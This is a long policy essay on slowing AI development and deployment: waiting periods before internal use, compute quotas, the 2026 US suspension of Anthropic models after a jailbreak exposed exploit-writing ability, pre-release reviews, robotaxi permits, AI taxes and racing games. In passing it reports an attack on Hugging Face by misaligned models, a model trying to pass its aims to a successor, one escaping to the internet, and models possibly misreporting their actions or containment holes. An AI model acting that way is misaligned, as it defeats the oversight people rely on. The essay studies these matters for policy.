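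A company could technically meet Brinton's condition by releasing a model at a price almost nobody would pay. Anthropic's practice of releasing one model under two names raises a less obvious difficulty. Fable 5, which was public, and Mythos 5, which was not, differed only in their safeguards. If the release of Fable met the condition, Anthropic's researchers could use the unrestricted version, which the public had never tried. Otherwise, they might have to do research using a model whose classifiers sometimes block harmless requests.

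All of these rules allow safety testing during the wait, so none of them would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during such testing. A waiting period can keep a misaligned model away from its successor's training, but the developer also has to contain the model while testing it.

### What the waiting time is worth

A two-week wait is short even for routine testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Two weeks include only ten business days. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three of those weeks evaluating it. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would allow at least two rounds of testing on that schedule, with some time between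 them to fix problems.

Finding out why a model misbehaved takes longer than noticing that it did. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations to establish, for example, whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a 14-day wait would probably end before investigators had an answer.

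Waiting periods also slow development, though by less than their advocates might hope. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of applying a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027. In the median result, AI that fully automates AI research arrives about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model and estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, because a mistake in the forecasting model could affect both.

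Each new model has its own waiting period, so the total delay is longer than one wait. But it's shorter than all the waits combined, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that there would be six more generations of models before humans could no longer stop AI, and that no progress would happen during each 14-day wait. That gives a total delay of 84 days, which Häggström considered hopelessly little. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half that.

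The effect also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of progress is proportional to the ability of the newest model that researchers may use. Without a wait, ability grows at a yearly rate g. With a wait of L years, it settles at a lower rate s, given by

s = g × e^(−sL)

The last factor is the newest permitted model's ability as a share of the newest model's ability. The faster AI improves, the further a model of a given age falls behind.

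| Waiting period | If ability would otherwise double every 12 months | If it would otherwise double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Doubles every 12.3 months | Doubles every 2.3 months |
| 60 days | Doubles every 13.3 months | Doubles every 3.1 months |
| Nine months | Doubles every 17.2 months | Doubles every 5.8 months |

A 60-day wait slows progress by about 10% in the first case and makes each doubling take more than 50% longer in the second. The effect would be smaller where human researchers or the supply of chips limit the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that waiting periods have the most effect when AI is improving fast enough to be dangerous. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up its own development that much should also expect the rule to be only a small burden.

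A fixed waiting period ends on schedule whether or not the tests went well. Wang mentions that the wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition. The AI Futures Project's most demanding proposal is for outside assessors to estimate each company's risk and for the government to set a limit, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that caught a model trying to pass its aims to its successor would then have a strong reason to withdraw it, even if its waiting period had ended long ago. But nobody can measure such a risk reliably, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates, whereas a fixed date is much harder to dispute. Regulators could use both, with a minimum wait for every model and a longer one for any that fails its tests.

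### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the months after the July attack. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

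OpenAI described the resulting system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to look for holes in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release.

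These changes address the July incident more directly than a waiting period would, because they apply while the company is training and testing a model. But the 35-second halt is useful only after someone has noticed a problem, and the attack on Hugging Face went on for days. Using models to test their own containment is cheap and thorough, but OpenAI has to trust them to report what they find. The reviews are the most like a waiting period, since they could delay internal use by a day or by months, depending on how strict OpenAI is with itself.

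In late September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model after safety tests. According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the concerns were whether the model stayed within its instructions and accurately reported what it had done. Both concerns apply equally when OpenAI's own engineers use the model. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem might not fix the problem's cause.

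Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will use the extra six weeks or more to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

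The company has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, are making the same move. It now uses restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Parekh, the company has also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, and its models did much of the searching. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were.

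Lifland estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the model somewhat understated the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than in November. The delay's value therefore comes almost entirely from the security and alignment work. A company that assigned the same 100 people to that work without delaying training might get much of the benefit, but in January its new model would already be training on systems still being repaired.

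The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Delaying internal deployment postpones the risk from internal use more directly than starting training later does. However, the company is also keeping its newest frontier models from the public while it works on better classifiers for catching misuse. If staff get those models after a 14-day wait while customers wait months, the gap between internal and public access will grow.

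### Failures that appear only in wide use

A developer also learns less about a model while it is out of use. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that misalignment may not become apparent until a system is operating in complicated real situations. A longer delay lets testers try more tasks, but they still won't see the variety of requests that millions of users make. This is the learning-by-doing problem from the models of technology adoption. It applies to internal use too, since engineers ask for things that testers wouldn't think of.

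Groups of agents make the problem harder. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing each agent alone can't always predict how agents behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer might test ten agents for 90 days and miss something that only happens with a thousand. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training prevents real break-ins, but it may add to the difficulty because it makes the laboratory less like the conditions customers will use the model in.

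A company can learn a lot about a new model by first using it where less is at stake than in AI research. The AI Futures Project concedes that internal use helps a developer assess a model's alignment, but would prefer that developers deploy models first in lower-stakes settings. For example, a company could let its customer service or accounting staff use a model for two months before its researchers do. Anthropic's and Amodei's rules allow this because they restrict only capability research. Wang's rule doesn't, so a company following it would test a model for longer but have less experience of its ordinary use.

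Stronger versions of Brinton's rule and the nine-month lag could let the public use a model before the company that built it does. Independent researchers could then study the strongest models, and policymakers would see what new models can do before those models had changed the company's research. More people would have the same tools, so a small group inside one company would have less of an advantage over everyone else.

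The risk of misuse is a serious argument against keeping the gap between internal use and public release short. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back the first models able to help with a catastrophic attack would probably reduce the danger in the short run. Beyond about a year, it says, the effect is unclear, since public release also shows defenders what to prepare for. Perhaps the biggest downside it identifies is that public release could speed up AI research elsewhere. Rivals could use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which would shrink the leader's advantage and speed up the whole field. The post still favours small gaps, and recommends against delaying public release unless a company also slows development and internal use. But this conclusion is tentative, and it rests on the judgment that Mythos-level models pose little risk of global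 catastrophe. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, it would be reckless to require the company to release it publicly before using it for research, and the company would do better to do neither.

### Slowing development by serving more customers

A rule that ties research use to public release also gives companies a reason to rush releases. Suppose Anthropic needs two more months to improve the classifiers on a new model. If its researchers can use the model in the meantime, the company loses only sales by waiting. Under Brinton's rule, waiting would also slow its research, and managers might decide that the existing classifiers were good enough. The rule could then reduce the risk from misalignment but increase misuse. A government could avoid this by requiring the model to pass a safety review before either customers or the company's researchers could use it.

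The AI Futures Project's proposal for dividing up computing power creates a sharper conflict. Companies would have to spend minimum shares of their compute on certain uses, for example 70 percent on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capabilities would.

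Publication is meant to discourage companies from using the safety share of compute for capability research. An auditor can't easily tell the two kinds of research apart, but a company that did capability research with this compute would pay the full cost and give its competitors the results. But companies may keep their best methods out of the published work, and safety research on outdated methods is less useful. The group would therefore start with a 5 percent share, allow approved exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety results.

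The customer share also has loopholes. A developer could sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The developer could also train new models on its records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither, with auditors inside each company to check and protection for whistleblowers. A company could still generate a large stock of data before the rule took effect and use it later.

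The customer share would also push AI into wider use, as would the group's simpler proposal to reserve all compute for customers. Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its chips to serve customers and the law requires 70 percent. If it keeps the same number of chips, it has to supply 75 percent more computing to customers, and it will probably have to cut prices to sell it all. Firms that were hesitating because of the cost of AI agents would then adopt them sooner. The displaced workers in the models of adjustment costs would have less time to retrain, even though AI would be improving more slowly.

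Part of that harm would be temporary. Slower development means customers have weaker models for longer, and those models may not be able to replace whole jobs. A clerk could face cheaper AI next year, but AI that can do everything a clerk does could take several more years to arrive. Whether the clerk gains depends on how much of the job today's models can already do.

A tax on AI use would slow adoption but also make it harder for the company to sell the computing power it had to provide. If the stock of chips is fixed, a government can slow both research and use only by moving computing power to safety work, leaving chips idle or getting companies to buy fewer. The amount of useful safety research there is to run limits the first option, and the other two are expensive for companies that have already borrowed to build data centres.

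A waiting period doesn't force this choice, because a company can hold a new model back from research without moving its other computing, and can hold it back from customers for the same 60 days. Most of the delay from the compute floor also comes while AI is relatively weak, whereas the nine-month lag slows progress more at higher levels of capability, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable.

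## Government limits on release and adoption

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it at any time. A government can bind every developer and can also restrict the hospitals, employers and transport companies that use AI. By December 2026 the US government had a voluntary review for new models and had once forced two released models off the market. California had used permits to regulate driverless cars for years. Most other limits on adoption were still bills or proposals.

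| Instrument | Status | Trigger | What it limits | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | US executive order, voluntary | Strong hacking ability in a closed model | Access in the weeks before release | Nobody directly |
| Export-control letter | US law, in a new and disputed use | Commerce Department's judgment | Use by foreign nationals | Commerce Department |
| Driverless-car permits | California law | A company's application, or a safety failure | Areas, roads and conditions | Two state agencies |
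| Sector limits and sandboxes | Law in some places | The kind of use | One profession or task | Sector regulators |
| Taxes on automation or AI use | Proposals | Purchase or use | The cost of adopting AI | Tax authorities |
| Limits tied to job losses | Proposals | A labour statistic | The pace of adoption | Undecided |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US bill | Listed traits of a system | Mainly development | Probably a new federal department |

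### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce prohibiting foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The restriction applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

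The government was worried about a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon. Their prompt got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, as it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several found the same flaws, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

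During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reported. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

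On this account, almost three weeks offline produced a fix for something people could already do with other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the Commerce Department has offered little to counter it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials had some reason to act before testing, given how good the underlying model was at hacking, but checking whether older models could do the same would probably have taken a day or two.

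The suspension may have had more effect on later models. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said such letters don't require the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

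The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which fits better, but both powers apply only if there is an export.

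Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology itself, such as source code, is released to that person. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that access eventually amounts to release because of the risk of distillation. That argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because the regulations exempt compiled programs even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

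### GPT-5.6, from twenty companies to everyone

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June about 20 companies got access, all with government approval. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

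CAISI tested the model over the next week and a half, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three versions, OpenAI said it also planned to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It had already used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break them.

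General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. It is unclear what those changes were, and Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had altered the model at all. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the review removed a danger or only delayed the launch.

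The officials mainly worried about what hackers could do with GPT-5.6. But Nolan reports that Sol was also one of the two OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face. The other was a stronger research model, so it is unclear how much Sol contributed. Still, a review focused on misuse can miss harm that a model causes without being misused.

### Voluntary review or licensing without rules

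No law required OpenAI to wait. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), inviting developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. The agencies had 60 days to work out the review procedures, and GPT-5.6 was reviewed before any were in place.

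The finished framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30 days, the developer has to limit its employees' access, store the model securely and log who uses it. These limits could serve as a short waiting period for internal use, but officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, and by then staff may have been using earlier versions for weeks.

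The framework excludes open models, which is a strange gap in a system for checking models before release, because nobody can recall an open model afterward. The gap matters less while open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, because officials will usually have seen similar abilities in a closed model first.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had taken its main competitor's best models off the market. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described a licensing regime in which officials seemed to be improvising the rules. The libertarian Cato Institute expects government approval of models to bring political favouritism and rules that suit established companies.

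The White House rejects this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios for its *Scoop* on the release of GPT-5.6. The official said companies decide when and how widely to release their models, and pointed out that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

The order says only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, which leaves Commerce's export powers untouched. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary route. A company can refuse a review, but it has been warned that the bureau might then restrict its models. The critics are right about how the system works in practice, even if no official ever issues a licence.

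Such a system is easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a model that competes with one from a company the president's family has invested in. It also points to the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI was treated similarly soon afterwards, which is some evidence that Anthropic's politics weren't the reason.

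Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect and gives large companies an advantage. The White House showed the framework to the companies it invited to meetings but did not publish it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that just because something was unclassified didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with this, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups on the left and right wanted the rules published. The rules were still not public by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

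Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen. That reason doesn't apply to deadlines, rights of appeal or the way officials choose trusted partners.

Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear procedures. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on added ability. If Commerce had needed a high score to act, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI models and would benefit from a high threshold.

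### Driverless cars in California

California requires companies to get permits from two agencies before they can run a commercial driverless car service. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Companies test first with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and then apply to deploy. A permit covers only the places and conditions the agencies have approved, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Companies also need insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

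Companies testing self-driving cars in California have to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV doesn't intend these reports for comparing companies, and they would be unreliable for that because a company can lower its count by testing on easy roads.

In 2018 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, received permission to test cars without a driver. From August 2023 it could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. In March 2024 it got approval to expand to Los Angeles and to use freeways, but it didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a new safety plan covering a wider area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

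Cruise, then owned by General Motors, got permission to offer paid rides throughout San Francisco on the same day as Waymo and lost it within eleven weeks. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its vehicles "are not safe for public operation" (Hawkins, 2023, *California DMV suspends Cruise robotaxi permit safety*). The DMV also accused Cruise of failing to show officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

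Cruise's case showed that the regulator depends on the company for much of its evidence. Waymo's case exposed another weakness in the system. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its own freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction zones, according to SFist (2026). Federal records showed that its cars had entered closed construction areas 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area (Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Waymo later resumed the service, but in November several of its cars entered another construction closure, and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

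California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides nationwide. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

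Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A difference that large over that distance is unlikely to be chance, though Waymo chose the comparison itself. The analysis is weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and so would have caused only about three over the same distance. It also provides little evidence about freeways if most of the miles were on city streets.

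The freeway ban is therefore consistent with a very good overall record. California could remove the riskiest part of the service and keep the part that seems to prevent injuries. Commerce did not restrict Fable 5 this selectively, although it was technically possible. Fable's classifiers already passed hacking questions to a weaker model, so officials could have asked Anthropic to block all security questions for a few weeks and leave the model available for uses such as accounting and drug design.

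Driverless cars are easier to regulate than language models in other ways too. A police officer can see a car drive into a construction site, but a chatbot's help with a crime may go unnoticed outside the company that runs it. California can also keep adjusting its rules for driverless cars. In April 2026, the state announced regulations that strengthened enforcement and opened the system to trucks and public transport, according to the California DMV's *DMV Latest News*.

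### Limits on particular uses

Some governments already ban certain uses of AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 for violators. Licensed therapists there can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. The European Union's AI law bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

Such laws forbid a precisely defined service, but people can often get something similar elsewhere. Illinois can stop a company from selling an AI therapist, but a lonely teenager can still confide in a general chatbot. Professions also have an interest in the outcome. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members compete with the software, supported the ban. Those members may also know best what harm bad therapy does, so their support doesn't show that the law was a mistake.

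A regulatory sandbox can also be a supervised trial of a single task. In early 2026 Utah allowed Doctronic, a health company, to use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The trial excluded some riskier drugs, including opioids.

If 250 cases produced no mistakes, regulators could rule out an error rate above about 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence (using the approximation of 3 divided by the number of cases). That may be good enough for a harmless mistake, such as sending a prescription to the wrong pharmacy. But if the mistake is prescribing a dangerous drug combination, a system that renewed a million prescriptions a year could still make it up to 12,000 times. Regulators would need a larger trial or continued spot checks before expanding the service, or the sandbox may delay the rollout without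 finding the most serious errors.

### Taxes on automation and AI use

Taxes meant to slow the adoption of AI are still only proposals. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. South Korea then reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation, which commentators called the first robot tax, though it imposed no new tax. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" that might take 3 percent of the revenue from AI use, mainly as a way to share the profits. (A token is a fragment of text, and developers usually charge by the token.)

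In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a starting tax of 16 percent or less can slow automation because machines are at first only slightly cheaper than workers. AI could be far cheaper. If an AI agent costs $5,000 a year and replaces a clerk who costs $50,000, a 16 percent tax adds $800 and the firm still saves $44,200. The tax would have to reach 900 percent to remove the saving. A modest tax would therefore raise money for displaced workers and discourage uses of AI that barely save money, but it would do little to protect the clerk's job.

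Legislators would also have to decide what to tax. A fixed charge per token raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens and the smaller Luna at $6, so a charge of $1.50 per million would add 5 percent to the price of Sol's output and 25 percent to Luna's, even though Sol is presumably better at replacing people. The tax on a given task also shrinks as models need fewer tokens to do it. A tax on a percentage of revenue avoids both problems. A tax that applies only above some level of capability would spare simple chatbots, but developers could respond by selling models just below the threshold.

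Open-weight models are the main way to evade a tax on token sales, since a firm that runs one on its own chips doesn't buy tokens. A government could tax the chips or the electricity instead, but that would also tax weather forecasting and scientific research.

### Limits that follow job losses

A government could tighten limits only when jobs disappear, instead of setting the pace in advance. For example, a tax on AI use could start at zero and rise each time employment in exposed occupations fell another 5 percent behind the rest of the economy. Firms would pay nothing if AI did not harm workers. Such a tax would resemble an adaptive speed limit, except that a legislature could lower the tax again when the labour market recovered.

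Governments don't yet have a reliable trigger for limiting AI deployment. If the threshold had been a 10-point gap in young people's employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, the gap in ADP's payroll data would have crossed it by 2024, while the gap in the Census Bureau's survey would not have come close. Layoffs would be an even worse measure, because they don't include jobs that employers never fill.

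Asking employers why they cut jobs doesn't help much either. In March 2025 New York added a box to its mass-layoff forms for companies to tick if automation was a reason, but no company ticked it for most of the first year. Employers would have even less reason to be honest if ticking the box could raise their taxes.

Even accurate statistics arrive late. If AI agents began to replace whole jobs quickly, officials might need several months to collect the figures and several more to confirm that the change wasn't temporary. Meanwhile, firms would have a strong incentive to automate before the tax rose. Starting with a small tax would reduce that incentive, but everyone would then pay something even if the danger never materialised.

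### Bans and moratoria

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

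The bill targets development, but its effect on deployment depends on which traits it lists as precursors. If models already on sale have those traits, as Reason's headline implies, companies would have to withdraw them from customers who rely on them. If the list covers only future systems, the bill would not slow the adoption of existing models. It would then do little for a call-centre worker whose employer can already replace them with AI, and the case for it would rest on catastrophic risks.

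In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after adding privacy notices, a way for users to object to training on their data, and an age check. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The order led OpenAI to change its product, but it seems to have reduced use of ChatGPT for only about two days.

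### Speed against safeguards

These instruments fail in different ways, and the ratings below are judgments rather than measurements.

| Instrument | Precision | Speed of adjustment | Evasion | Capture by incumbents | Political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and export letters | Low as used in 2026 | Days | Open models are exempt | High risk while rules are secret | High risk |
| Driverless-car permits | High | Days to withdraw, months or years to expand | Difficult | Some risk, as testing is expensive | Lower risk, as rules are public |
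| Sector limits and sandboxes | High | Slow, unless the regulator has discretion | Easy with general chatbots | Professions may protect themselves | Some risk |
| Taxes | Low at a single rate | Usually a new law | Open-weight models, use abroad | Lobbying for exemptions | Some risk |
| Limits tied to job losses | Only as good as the data | Months behind events | Misreported causes | Lobbying over the formula | Pressure on statisticians |
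| Broad bans | Low | Very slow | Use or development abroad | Existing products may escape | Depends on the definitions |

Review burdens small companies more than large ones. OpenAI could keep engineers in Washington for the whole GPT-5.6 review and sell older models in the meantime. A start-up with one product might run out of money before officials reviewed it. Fixed deadlines, published fees and a review limited to models that add dangerous abilities would help.

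The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 within days because it didn't have to publish its reasons, consult other departments or convince a judge. An ordinary rulemaking would have removed most of the potential for abuse, but it could have taken longer than open-weight developers need to catch up. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

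One version would let Commerce suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after seven days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had until June 19, 2026 to explain in court why a three-day-old model had to stay offline over a capability that Haiku 4.5 also had. It could have shown the judge any classified evidence in private.

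## Competition, defection and coordination

A law can make every developer in a country slow down at the same time, but a company that slows down voluntarily has to guess whether its rivals will keep going and take its customers. Game theorists call it defection when a developer speeds up, or refuses to slow down, while others hold back.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the first company's payoffs, and the second company's are the same with the roles reversed.

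| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company earns 1 more by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios described the AI industry as an example of it in July 2026.

Now add a fine of 2 for racing, and let q be the probability that a regulator detects it. The expected fine is 2q, so pacing is the better choice when

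3 > 4 − 2q, if the rival paces

1 > 2 − 2q, if the rival races

Both conditions hold once q exceeds one half. More generally, a fine of F works if q is above 1/F. A fine of 10 needs only a chance of detection above 10 percent, while a fine below 1 fails even if the regulator catches everyone.

The companies may also share a danger. Suppose that if either of them races, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 20. That takes 2 off every payoff except the one for pacing together:

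| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 | −1 |
| Company races | 2 | 0 |

A company now does best to pace if its rival paces, but it still does best to race otherwise. Its choice therefore depends on whether it trusts its rival to pace. With these numbers, it should pace if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

Trust requires both companies to see the danger. If the rival thinks the risk is only 2 percent, it still values racing alone at 3.6, so it will race. The worried company then does better by racing too.

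The second table also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer doubled the risk to 20 percent, racing against a racer would be worth −2 and pacing against one −1, so a company should pace whatever its rival did. A company that says it is pointless to slow down alone is therefore assuming that its own racing adds little to the danger, which in this example means less than 5 percentage points.

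Some people inside the companies think the total danger is large. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. But that is one person's estimate, and it doesn't measure how much of the danger any single company adds.

### More rivals and more information

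*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

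If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses

s = µ / (en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety. If everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival cuts safety the most.

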